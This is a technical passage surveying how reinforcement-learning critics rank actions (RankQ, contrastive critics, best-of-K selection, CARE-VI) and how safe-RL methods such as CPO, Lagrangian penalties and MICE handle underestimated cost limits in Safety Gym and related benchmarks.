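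In cell [2,4] of the cliff grid, a limit of −20 on the true action values blocks only down, the step into the cliff. Advantage learning with β = 0.9 leaves the value of right at −8 but lowers the values of up and left from −10 to −28 and of down from −113 to −1058. The same limit now also blocks up and left, and these two false-unsafe errors come from the learning rule, not noise. To avoid them, the designer would have to convert the values back or keep a separate critic for safety.

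The consistent operator can also reorder the actions below the best one, because it widens the gap more for actions that leave the agent in the same state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and there are two inferior actions. Waiting keeps the agent in the same state and is truly 1 point worse than the best action. A detour always takes the agent elsewhere and is 2 points worse. The operator widens the gap for waiting to 10 and leaves the gap for the detour at 2, so the detour now ranks second. This matters only when a safety rule blocks the best action and the agent has to take the next one. If the block lasts one step, waiting is the better choice and the new order is wrong. If the block is permanent, the new order is right, because an agent that waits will keep waiting and lose 10 points in all.

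## Critics judged by how they order actions: studies of 2026

Advantage learning starts from an estimate of the return and then widens the gaps. Lin and Zhou (2019), in *Ranking Policy Gradient*, proposed dropping the estimate and learning only the order of the actions. They argued that on complicated tasks a value function may order actions well even though its numbers are hardly accurate. Their method gives each action a score λ (lambda), and the difference between two scores sets the probability that action i ranks above action j:

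p_ij = e^(λ_i − λ_j) / (1 + e^(λ_i − λ_j)).

The pairwise ranking policy multiplies an action's probabilities against all the others:

π(a_i | s) = product of p_ij over every j ≠ i.

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first action ranks above the second with probability 0.73 and above the third with probability 0.88, so the policy takes it with probability 0.64. The other two actions get 0.20 and 0.03. The total falls short of 1, which doesn't matter to a greedy agent, because the formula treats the comparisons as independent and they can therefore contradict one another (a above b, b above c, c above a).

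Training raises the score of the action taken, relative to the other actions, in proportion to the episode's total reward. Adding 100 to all three scores would not change the probabilities, and Lin and Zhou point out that the size of a score does not estimate the return.

Several studies of 2026 also looked at how critics order actions. Most still used a critic that estimates values, and either trained it to order actions better or measured how well it did so.

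### RankQ: training on deliberately worse actions

Trial and error on a real robot is slow and can damage it. Researchers therefore often begin with offline learning, in which the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded attempts. In offline-to-online learning, the agent then makes new attempts and learns from them.

A robot's actions are continuous, so the agent can't list them all and take the one with the highest value. Instead, a second network, the actor, outputs an action, and training shifts that output in the direction that raises the critic's value most steeply. The critic's ranking of nearby actions therefore determines the direction of the shift.

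Recorded attempts cover only a small part of the possible actions. The critic may greatly overestimate an action that is not in the recordings, and during offline training the agent cannot try the action to correct the error. Conservative Q-Learning, or CQL, lowers the values of the actor's proposals relative to the recorded actions. Its successor Cal-QL does the same but does not push values below that of a reference policy. Choi and Xu (2026) object in *RankQ* that both methods favor any recorded action over any new one, even when most of the recordings are failures.

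RankQ separates the successful recordings from the failed ones. For each action in a successful attempt, it generates four kinds of action that are probably worse:

- A noisy action adds a small random error to the successful one.
- A very noisy action adds twice that error.
- A random action can lie anywhere in the allowed range.
- A permuted action comes from a different recorded situation.

The training loss pushes the value of the successful action above all four. It also pushes the noisy action above the very noisy one, and the very noisy one above the random one. For a failed attempt, it only pushes the recorded action above a random one. Each pair adds

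log(1 + e^(Q(worse) − Q(better)))

to the loss. A pair with equal values adds 0.69. If the better action leads by 3, the pair adds only 0.05, and if it trails by 3, the pair adds 3.05. RankQ combines these terms with ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning, the family of updates to which Q-learning and SARSA belong, so the values keep some connection to the reward.

The method assumes that an action close to a successful one is, on average, better than an action further away. Choi and Xu acknowledge that this can fail where nearby actions lead to very different results. For example, if driving straight along a cliff road succeeds, a slight turn toward the edge counts as a noisy action and a sharp turn away from it as a very noisy one, but only the slight turn makes the car fall.

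Choi and Xu tested RankQ on a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, the model first trained on 200 recordings of its own attempts at a task and then on 800 new attempts. The success rates below are averages over three training runs.

| Simulated task | Before training | Best method without ranking | RankQ |
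|---|---|---|---|
| Put a carrot on a plate | 73.5% | 83.5% | 93.0% |
| Stack two cubes | 24.0% | 29.7% | 94.0% |
| Put a spoon into a bowl | 20.5% | 39.3% | 80.0% |

RankQ's lead was largest on the two tasks where nearly 80% of the recordings were failures, which supports the objection to CQL and Cal-QL. On cube stacking, a smoother version of CQL and a version conditioned on success stayed near the starting level. RankQ's success rate fell sharply without the permuted actions but barely changed without the random ones. When the ranking terms applied only to the offline stage, the average success rate fell from 60% to 33% during the online stage, with large differences between runs.

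RankQ's advantage was smaller on standard benchmarks. It performed about as well as Cal-QL on two of three tasks with a simulated hand. It gained most in a large maze that a four-legged robot had to cross, where it succeeded in 91% and 85% of attempts with two different sets of recordings, compared with 83% and 74% for the best other methods.

A harder version of cube stacking varied the scene, the lighting and the camera position, and the model's initial success rate was 8%. After training, RankQ succeeded in 88.0% of attempts, Cal-QL in 74.3%, CQL in 69.0% and plain TD learning in 12.8%. In this experiment, Choi and Xu also measured ordering accuracy, which is how often each critic valued a successful action above each of the four kinds of worse action.

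RankQ was the most accurate on all four kinds of action. CQL and Cal-QL were about as accurate on random and very noisy actions but less accurate on noisy and permuted ones, although they approached RankQ on noisy actions later in training. Plain TD learning was the least accurate and improved most slowly. The methods that ordered actions more accurately also succeeded more often. But the test used the same kinds of action that RankQ trains on, so RankQ was almost certain to do best. The test also relied on the assumption that the altered actions were worse.

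Choi and Xu tested each policy on a real robot arm with 72 arrangements of the cubes. The original model stacked the cubes 31 times and Cal-QL's policy 61 times. RankQ's policy from 40% of the way through online training stacked them 64 times, and its final policy 61 times. A lead of three stacks in 72 could easily be chance. RankQ's final policy had learned to drop the cube from a height, which saved time in the simulator, where cubes barely bounce. Cubes bounce more on a real table, so an action that ranked first in simulation was no longer the best.

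### Recognizing a goal without ordering the actions

Many robot policies can generate dozens of plausible actions for the same situation. In best-of-K selection, the agent samples K of these actions and takes the one with the highest critic score. In *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, Singh (2026) examined what happens when the critic has been trained to make a different comparison from the one this selection requires.

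The critics in these studies are contrastive and score a state, an action and a goal together. During training, the state and action come from a recorded path, and the critic learns to give a goal that the path later reached a higher score than unrelated goals. One network turns the state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and another turns the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). The score is their inner product, φ(s, a) · ψ(g). A variant uses the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which keeps the score between −1 and 1.

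Training therefore compares goals for a fixed action, while best-of-K selection compares actions for a fixed goal. In theory, one score can serve both purposes. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the inner-product score becomes

f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ] + c,

where p(g | s, a) is the discounted probability of arriving at the goal after the action, p(g) is how common the goal is in the data, and c is a constant. Only p(g | s, a) depends on the action, so the score orders the actions correctly for the policy that collected the data. The cosine version has no such guarantee.

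A trained critic only approximates this formula, and an error that is harmless when comparing goals can still put actions in the wrong order. Suppose p(g) is 0.001, a direct move raises the probability to 0.020 and a detour raises it to 0.015. With c = 0, the formula gives scores of 3.00 and 2.71. Either move makes an unrelated goal ten times less likely than usual, which gives that goal a score of −2.30. A critic that overrates the detour by 0.5 still scores the right goal more than 5 points above the unrelated one, but it ranks the detour above the direct move.

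Singh found this pattern on OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. The contrastive critics scored a goal that the path reached higher than an unrelated goal in 96% to 100% of cases on all eight tasks. On PointMaze, where a point moves through a maze, the inner-product critic reached 97% and a critic trained with TD learning reached 89%. When the unrelated goals came from paths that passed nearby, these figures fell to 67% and 51%.

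Judging the critics by how they order actions gave the opposite result. Singh fixed 1,500 combinations of state and goal in PointMaze, sampled a pool of 64 actions for each, and ranked every pool with each critic. The reference ranking came from the average of three separately trained value networks, and the main results cover the 688 combinations where the differences between actions clearly exceeded the networks' disagreement. Agreement with the reference was measured by Kendall's τ (tau), the share of pairs in the same order as the reference minus the share in the opposite order. The TD critic scored 0.90, the inner-product critic 0.41 and the cosine critic 0.23. Without ties, this means they ordered about 95%, 70% and 62% of pairs correctly. The TD critic's score is somewhat inflated because the reference networks learned in the same way.

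### When more candidates make the choice worse

To avoid relying on a learned reference, Singh also built a problem with exact values. A point in a plane moves by whatever step the agent chooses, and the value of a step is minus the distance that remains to the goal:

Q(s, a, g) = −‖s + a − g‖.

The training data contain only steps up to 0.40 long. In the test, the goal is never more than 0.24 away, so the best step is always of a length that the training data cover. Each pool contains 256 candidates, and 71% of them are longer than any step in the training data. The table gives averages over five training runs.

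| How the agent chooses | Extra distance to the goal, compared with the best candidate | Choices longer than any training step |
|---|---|---|
| TD critic | 0.078 | 1% |
| At random | 0.570 | 71% |
| Cosine critic | 0.644 | 60% |
| Inner-product critic | 0.978 | 94% |

The cosine critic's runs varied so much that its average is hard to distinguish from random choice, but the inner-product critic did clearly worse than random. For every contrastive critic, the score of the selected step rose and its true value fell as K grew. The TD critic's selections stayed close to the best candidate throughout.

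A larger pool can do harm because it is more likely to contain a poor action that the critic overrates. Suppose 1% of the proposals are poor actions that the critic scores above all the others. A pool of K candidates contains at least one of them, and the agent therefore takes one, with probability 1 − 0.99^K, which is 47% for K = 64 and 92% for K = 256. Thrun and Schwartz's result about the maximum of noisy estimates concerned the value used in an update, whereas here the maximum determines which action the agent takes.

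Singh traced most of the problem to the training signal. TD learning uses graded rewards or values, whereas contrastive training only indicates which goal matches. On PointMaze, a larger network raised the contrastive critic's τ from 0.41 to 0.46. Switching to TD training with the original network raised it to 0.70, and making both changes raised it to 0.90.

Better ordering did not produce a clear gain when the agent carried out its choices. For 102 of the PointMaze combinations, Singh restored the simulator to the starting state, executed the selected action and let the same policy finish every attempt. The TD critic's choice raised the discounted return by 0.012 over a random candidate, and the inner-product critic's raised it by 0.007. The difference between the two critics was within the margin of error. Only one action differed in an attempt of up to 300 steps, so the policy had plenty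 of time to correct a poor start. The reference networks were not reliable enough for the same ordering test on AntMaze and HumanoidMaze, which use simulated legged robots instead of a point.

### How a critic that is right 57% of the time can help

The cosine critic on PointMaze ordered about 62% of pairs correctly, yet the actions it selected were worse than the average candidate. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a critic with lower measured accuracy considerably helped a language-model agent on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it completes the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, so the value of a state is the probability of success from there.

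At every step, the language model proposed four actions. Gao and colleagues tried each distinct proposal in a copy of the game, the critic estimated the value of each resulting state, and the agent took the action that led to the highest value. The agent completed 70.4% of 274 games this way, compared with 56.9% when it took the most frequent of the four proposals and 54.4% when it took a single proposal. Another version took an action if it finished the task immediately and otherwise used the majority vote. It completed only 59.5% of games, so most of the critic's gain came from comparing intermediate steps.

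Outside a game, an agent usually can't try four actions and undo three of them. When the critic instead valued a second model's predictions of what each action would lead to, the success rate was still 66.4%.

Gao and colleagues also tested the critic's ordering directly. At randomly chosen states, they continued the episode three times after each proposed action and compared the success rates. The critic correctly ordered 57% of the 195 pairs of actions with different success rates. Its accuracy was 53% in the half of pairs where its two values were closest, and 71% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded all three times and the other always failed, and the critic ordered 11 of these correctly.

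The figure of 57% probably understates the critic's accuracy, because three attempts are a poor measure of a success rate. Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%. If each gets three attempts and the results differ, the better action has more successes only 63% of the time, so even a perfect critic would appear wrong on more than a third of such pairs.

Counting pairs also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose the two success probabilities differ by 0.01 in 90 out of 100 choices and by 0.5 in the other ten. A critic that guesses on the 90 and gets nine of the ten right orders 54% of the pairs correctly, but it achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement over choosing at random. As in Farahmand's argument about action gaps, mistakes between nearly equal actions do little harm. Small improvements also add up, because an ALFWorld agent makes up to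 40 choices per game.

The results also depend on which candidate actions the critic ranks. The four proposals came from a policy that already completed more than half of the games, so a wrong choice among them was often still reasonable. In Singh's problem with exact values, most candidates lay outside the training data, where the contrastive critics' errors were largest. The percentage of correctly ordered pairs does not show whether the mistakes involve actions of nearly equal value or the actions ranked highest.

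In ScienceWorld, a harder text game of elementary science tasks, the critic was also more accurate when its values for two actions were further apart. Late in training, among pairs where one action led to success and the other to failure, it gave the higher value to the successful action 84% of the time when the gap was wide, but did little better than chance when the gap was narrower. In a comparison of otherwise identical methods, a critic that valued the predicted next state was right on 85% of the pairs with the widest gaps, compared with 76% for a critic that valued the action directly.

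### Results that depend on the test

Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mulligan*, used best-of-K selection on a real robot arm that had to insert a marker into a holder, place a nut on a peg and fix a rope in two clips. In each round, a person watched the robot and took over when it went wrong, and the researchers then retrained both the policy and the critic. They trained the policy only on human actions from successful attempts, and the critic on all the data, including failures. The critic then chose among 16 or 32 short action sequences proposed by the policy.

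The critic's choices brought little benefit in the early rounds and raised the success rate only once the robot had produced enough attempts of its own to learn from, so Ankile and colleagues used the critic on the robot only from the third round after the initial demonstrations. In the two tasks divided into stages, most of the improvement came at the insertion, where errors of about a millimeter matter. The early gains in grasping came instead from starting more attempts at positions where the robot had previously failed. Testing the same critic design only in the first round, or only on grasping, would have shown almost no benefit.

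By the last round, the full system succeeded 34, 10 and 16 percentage points more often on the three tasks than a policy trained only to imitate people. That comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because the two systems also differed in where their attempts began. A critic can also do well on one of three measures (overall success, success at one stage and the share of correctly ordered pairs) and badly on another.

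### Subtracting disagreement

When two candidates have similar scores, the critic's uncertainty can matter more than the difference between them. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, estimate that uncertainty with two critics and subtract their disagreement from their average:

score(a) = [ Q₁(a) + Q₂(a) ] / 2 − λ |Q₁(a) − Q₂(a)|,

where λ sets how much disagreement counts. If the critics value one action at 10 and 6 and another at 7.5 and 7.3, the averages are 8 and 7.4. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 6 and 7.3, so the second action ranks first.

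CARE-VI uses this ranking during training to pick the next action whose value enters the TD update. It keeps several candidates until the leader's advantage over the first excluded candidate is large compared with the disagreement. With ten candidates, a permitted error probability of 5%, a disagreement of 0.2 for each action and a minimum uncertainty of 0.05, the advantage must exceed 0.77. A third critic then values the selected action, so that, as in Double Q-learning, the estimate used to select an action does not also supply its value. CARE-VI caps the third critic's value at the average of the first two.

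Zou and colleagues added CARE-VI to three standard algorithms and tested each on four simulated movement tasks. CARE-VI gave the highest average return in all twelve combinations. These results don't show how often the ranking was correct.

Disagreement also does not reveal errors that both critics share, as Zou and colleagues note. If both overestimate an action by 5, the penalty is zero and the action keeps its inflated score. Critics trained on the same recordings can easily share such an error for an action that the recordings do not contain. The minimum uncertainty makes CARE-VI slower to commit to one candidate, but it does not lower the inflated score. For a critic that estimates harm, caution would mean adding the disagreement to the estimate instead of subtracting it.

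### Scores without a fixed zero or unit

On the cliff grid, adding 100 to every value left the greedy choice unchanged but made the safety limit ineffective. Scores trained only for order can shift in the same way, and their scale can change too, because the order fixes neither the zero point nor the scale. If a designer forbids every action that scores below 1.5, the rule blocks two actions when Lin and Zhou's scores are 2, 1 and 0, but only one when they are 20, 10 and 0, although the order is the same.

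A contrastive score has a similar problem even when the critic is perfect. With c = 0, a score of 3.00 means that the action makes an outcome about twenty times as likely as it usually is in the data. If the outcome is a collision with a usual probability of 0.001, the risk is 2%. If the usual probability is 0.0001, the risk is 0.2%. A 1% risk limit would rule out the action in the first case but allow it in the second, even though the score is the same.

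RankQ's values are closer to a usable scale because the critic also learns from rewards, but the ranking terms distort that scale. If the only reward is a 1 for success, two true values can differ by at most 1. A pair with that gap still adds 0.31 to the ranking loss, and widening the gap reduces the loss further. TD learning counteracts this, so the learned gap is a compromise that depends on the weights of the two losses.

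Even a critic trained to predict the probability of success can rank actions correctly but estimate that probability inaccurately. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent had to select a non-living thing and move it into a box. Selecting the air made success impossible, and all 24 attempts that continued from there failed. Going to the hallway instead led to success in 19 of 24 attempts. Critics from three training runs all ranked the two actions correctly, estimating the chance of success at 0.03 to 0.34 for selecting the air and 0.54 to 0.80 for going to the hallway. But a rule that rejects actions with an estimated chance below 0.2 would have blocked selecting the air in one run and allowed it in another.

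To compare a ranking score with a safety limit, a designer would have to measure how often actions with a given score cause harm. Without that measurement, best-of-K selection always returns an action, even when all K candidates are dangerous.

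## Safety Gym: limits on expected cost and critics that underestimate it

A designer can make an agent weigh harm against reward by subtracting a penalty for each failure, so that safety depends on how the agent ranks its actions. Suppose action A brings a reward of 10 and causes a failure with probability 0.1, while action B brings a reward of 8 and never fails. With a penalty of 30 per failure, A is worth 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 7 and B is worth 8, so B ranks first. If a critic estimates A's risk at 0.05, A seems to be worth 8.5 and ranks above B.

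Even with correct estimates, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for failure. If A's reward rose to 12, A's value would be 9 and the agent would choose it, although it would still fail one time in ten.

The right penalty weight is also hard to guess. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned the reward but incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

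In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei raise two objections to fixed penalties. A designer who knows how much harm is acceptable can't work out the matching penalty before running the algorithm, and a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not limit the harm during training. They recommend stating safety as a limit on expected cost, separate from the reward, as in the CMDP.

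### A penalty that adjusts itself

The adjustable penalty that many CMDP algorithms use is called the Lagrangian method. For a limit d on the expected cost J_c(π), it works with the combined objective

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [ J_c(π) − d ].

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of cost. Training shifts the policy to increase L, and after each round it changes the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + α [ J_c(π) − d ]),

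where α is a step size.

In the example with A and B, let each failure cost 1 and let the limit be 0.05. The best policy takes A half the time, which meets the limit exactly and earns 9 on average. The two actions tie at λ = 20, but a greedy agent can't settle on this even mix. If λ starts at 0 and α is 60, each round with A raises λ by 3. The agent takes A for seven rounds, until λ reaches 21, and then takes B. This lowers λ to 18, so the agent returns to A and alternates from then on. Its average risk approaches the limit, but every second policy has twice the permitted risk. Real policies change more gradually, but the same delay in adjusting λ can make their costs oscillate around the limit.

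If A's estimated risk is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the calculated excess over the limit is zero. The multiplier then stays at 0, and the agent takes A in every round at twice the permitted risk, even though A still ranks as the riskier action by estimated risk.

A designer can avoid this failure by estimating J_c from the costs counted in recent episodes instead of from a critic. The algorithm usually still needs a critic to work out which actions caused those costs and how to change the policy.

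### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian method is meant to meet the cost limit by the end of training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, is meant to meet it after every update. This requires predicting the cost of a policy that the agent has not yet tried.

CPO makes this prediction from cost advantages. The cost advantage of an action is its cost value minus the average cost value of the actions the present policy would take in that state. An advantage of −0.5 means that the action leads to 0.5 less expected cost than the policy's usual behavior. CPO looks for the policy with the highest expected reward advantage that satisfies two conditions:

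J_c(π_k) + E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

average KL divergence between the new policy and π_k ≤ δ.

Here π_k is the current policy, and E averages over the states that π_k visits and the actions that the new policy would take there. The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities have changed. The second condition keeps the new policy inside a trust region around π_k, because a very different policy would visit states that the data do not represent.

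Even with exact advantages, the prediction can be wrong, since the new policy does visit slightly different states. Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400ε. An ε of 0.02 would therefore allow a cost 28 units above the limit. A stricter version of the update does guarantee that every policy meets the limit, but Achiam and colleagues chose the looser one because the strict version takes very small steps.

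In practice, CPO shortens a proposed policy update until the estimated cost meets the limit. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost of each time step. Like the Lagrangian method, CPO uses a multiplier, but it calculates a new one at every update instead of adjusting the old one.

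In the tests, simulated robots ran in circles or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO's cost settled close to the limit on every task. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often overshot or undershot it during training. With that method, the four-legged robot roughly met its limit until about the 350th iteration, when it learned to run and its costs rose faster than the multiplier. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

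### Safety Gym and its first comparison

A broader test two years later gave the opposite result. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, released on November 21, 2019, is a set of simulated tasks for agents that must respect safety limits while they learn. Each task uses one of three robots: a simple point that turns and moves, a car with two driven wheels, or a four-legged robot called Doggo. The robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box to a target. Its surroundings contain hazards such as forbidden circles on the floor, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins.

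Safety Gym combines its three robots, three tasks and two levels of danger into 18 environments with costs, and nine more environments have no hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorize a safe route. By default, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise.

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with PPO and TRPO, two ordinary algorithms that ignored the costs, and with Lagrangian versions of both. The table shows averages over the 18 environments, with three training runs in each. Figures are relative to PPO's, so 0.25 means a quarter of PPO's result.

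| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but earned only between a quarter and a third of PPO's reward. CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either of them, but its excess cost was 59% of PPO's. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, so CPO's higher reward did not count in its favor. They called its poor result surprising, and one of them, Joshua Achiam, had also co-written the paper that introduced CPO.

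The last column matters most for safe exploration because it includes every unsafe step the agent took while learning. It doesn't show when the harm occurred, though. As Ray and colleagues acknowledge, a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

With a cost limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, an agent that meets the limit may still do something unsafe in 2.5% of its steps. That may be acceptable if the agent is brushing against a vase, but not if it is hitting a person.

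These scores are a record of the methods of 2019. In 2020, Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed a Lagrangian method that reacts faster, called PID Lagrangian after the proportional-integral-derivative controllers used in engineering. Its multiplier is

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂),

where Δ is the present excess over the limit, I is the excess accumulated over earlier rounds, ∂ is the latest rise in cost (or zero if the cost fell), and the three K's are weights. The older update uses only the accumulated excess. If the cost jumps from 30 to 40 under a limit of 25, the PID version also responds at once to the excess of 15 and the rise of 10.

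### Why cost estimates come out too low

A multiplier that adjusts faster can still be responding to an inaccurate cost estimate. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 20, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The lower estimate is 15 three times out of four and 25 otherwise, so it averages 17.5. A limit of 18 then appears to be met on average, although both actions exceed it. The agent hasn't misranked the actions, since their true costs are equal. With five such actions, the lowest estimate averages about 15.3.

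Underestimating costs is the reverse of Q-learning's overestimated rewards. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that this underestimation is a key reason policies exceed their cost limits during training. When a policy exceeds its limit, the algorithm shifts it toward actions with lower estimated costs, which are disproportionately those whose costs the critic underestimates. TD learning then passes the errors back to earlier states.

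The argument also covers algorithms that adjust a policy gradually instead of taking a minimum. Let π be the policy after a small step that uses the true costs, and π̂ the policy after a step of the same size that uses the estimates. With Q for the true average cost and Q̂ for the estimated one,

Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π) ≤ Q(π) ≤ Q(π̂).

The first inequality holds because π̂ minimizes the estimated cost, and the last holds because π minimizes the true cost. The middle one assumes that the critic does not overestimate the cost of π on average. If a critic's initial estimates are far too high, the conclusion may not follow.

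Gao and colleagues therefore measured the error. At intervals during training, they compared the critic's cost values for various states with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. For both CPO and PID Lagrangian, the critic's estimates were consistently and significantly too low across the environments they tested.

That is stronger evidence for the bias than for its effect on safety. CPO estimates the current policy's cost from sampled episodes and uses the critic only for the differences between actions. If the critic underestimated every state's cost by the same amount, those differences would not change. The harm comes from underestimating cost in dangerous states in particular, and the published curves do not show dangerous and safe states separately.

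### MICE: a memory of unsafe states

To raise the estimates where they matter, Gao and colleagues developed Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation, or MICE. It stores states in which the agent recently incurred a cost and charges extra for coming close to them. A random projection first compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving the distances between states. MICE then finds the ten stored states nearest to the current one and calculates an intrinsic cost, an added cost that the environment itself does not impose:

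c_I = √( Σ ξ / (l² + ξ) ).

The sum runs over the ten neighbors, l is the distance to each, and ξ (xi) is 0.001. If all ten neighbors coincide with the current state, the intrinsic cost is 3.16. It falls to 0.95 if they are all at a distance of 0.1, and to 0.10 if they are all at a distance of 1. MICE rescales these values before using them.

The cost critic then learns from the target

c + βc_I + γQ_c(s′, a′),

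where c is the ordinary cost and β (beta) sets the weight of the intrinsic one. A fixed weight could replace the underestimate with an overestimate, so MICE corrects β after each update:

β ← max(0, γⁿ [ β − αe / c_I ]).

n counts the updates, α is the step size, and e is the critic's estimate minus the true cost value. When the estimate is too low, e is negative and β rises. For example, if β = 1, α = 0.1, e = −5 and c_I = 1, the bracket equals 1.5. The true cost value is unknown, so MICE uses the discounted costs along sampled episodes instead.

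Gao and colleagues added MICE to both CPO and PID Lagrangian. They tested it on four navigation tasks from the *Safety-Gymnasium* benchmark (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and on four tasks in which simulated robots had to run fast without breaking a speed limit. Every method trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds, and the cost limit was 25.

MICE broke the limit much less than the other methods on the navigation tasks, with similar or higher reward. On the speed-limit tasks, its average cost stayed below 25 throughout training. That matched Sauté and Simmer, two methods that aim for no violations, and MICE earned more reward than either. PID Lagrangian earned more on one of these tasks, but only by exceeding the limit. The paper shows the results as learning curves without a table of final values, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

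When Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 episodes, the error of MICE's critic approached zero. They also tried the simpler remedy of training two cost critics and using the higher estimate. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, probably because the two networks' errors remained correlated.

The intrinsic cost corrects the critic, but it also makes the constraint stricter. The theoretical limit on MICE's cost equals CPO's limit minus the expected total intrinsic cost. A stricter constraint could reduce violations even if underestimation had not caused them.

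### Adding the same cost everywhere

To test whether strictness alone could explain the result, Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The constants reduced the agents' reward, and a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than a constant of 3. Gao and colleagues concluded that adding more to the cost estimate does not necessarily make an agent safer, but they did not say why violations were more frequent with the larger constant. The difference could also be due to chance, since it comes from comparing two learning curves.

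To see how the reversal could happen, suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has two policies to choose from. The first has a true cost of 22, which the critic estimates correctly. The second has a true cost of 40, but the critic estimates it at 20.

| Constant added | Estimate for the policy that truly costs 22 | Estimate for the policy that truly costs 40 | Policies that appear to meet the limit of 25 |
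|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 23 | both |
| 5 | 27 | 25 | only the one that costs 40 |
| 15 | 37 | 35 | neither |

Adding the constant raises both cost estimates equally, so the safe policy still has the higher estimate. As the constant grows, it therefore rules out the safe policy before the dangerous one. An addition that applies only near known dangers can correct the order of the estimates as well as their level. Gao and colleagues claim this advantage for the memory, although such a memory can't mark a danger that the agent hasn't yet encountered.

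### What the convergence proof covers

Gao and colleagues also proved that MICE's cost values converge to the correct ones. The proof covers a finite problem whose values fit in a table, whereas the experiments used neural networks. It also requires the agent to try every action, including the dangerous ones, infinitely often in every state, so the agent would cause every kind of harm many times while learning the true costs.

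The intrinsic cost fades because the rule for β includes the factor γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and below 0.01 after 500. The intrinsic cost therefore fades on a fixed schedule, whether or not the critic still underestimates the danger. The theorem requires this fading because a permanent intrinsic cost would leave the final values too high. However, the theorem does not ensure that the estimates are high enough while the agent is still learning.

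### Where order is enough and where it isn't

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) write in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* that a reward critic only needs to rank actions in the right order, but a cost critic whose estimates are too low may lead to an unsafe policy.

The claim about reward critics holds when the reward alone decides among policies that already meet the limit. It fails when an algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward, because the size of the reward difference also matters. In the example with A and B, advantage learning with β = 0.5 would lower B's value from 8 to 6, widening the reward gap from 2 to 4. The reward critic would still rank the actions correctly by reward. But after the penalty of 30 per failure, A would be worth 7 and B 6, so the agent would take A, the riskier action.

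Guo and colleagues' method learns from a fixed set of recordings. A diffusion model, a type of network that generates data by removing noise step by step, first learns to imitate the recorded behavior, and training then keeps the new policy close to it. The algorithm improves only the reward when the estimated cost is well below the budget, reduces only the cost when the estimate is well above it, and combines the two aims when the estimate is near it. An estimate that is too low can therefore make the algorithm improve the reward when it should be reducing the cost.

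To guard against this, Guo and colleagues train several cost critics, add a multiple of their standard deviation to their average, and compare the result with the cost limit. If three critics estimate a policy's cost at 14, 18 and 22, the average is 18 and the standard deviation is about 3.3. With a multiple of 1, the cautious estimate is 21.3, so the policy fails a limit of 20 that it would have passed on the average alone. The training loss also pushes the cost estimates upward. Guo and colleagues note that this caution leaves fewer policies to choose from.

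In tests on four running tasks with a cost limit of 10, the method's cost stayed between 0% and 89% of the limit. Each of the six other methods exceeded the limit on at least one task. The comparison doesn't show how much the cautious cost estimate contributed, since the methods differ in many other ways.

### Costs learned from comparisons

All these methods assume that somebody can write down the cost of each step. For a cost such as discomfort in a self-driving car, people may find it easier to watch two recordings and pick the safer one. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that costs learned from such comparisons can be too low even when they rank the recordings correctly.

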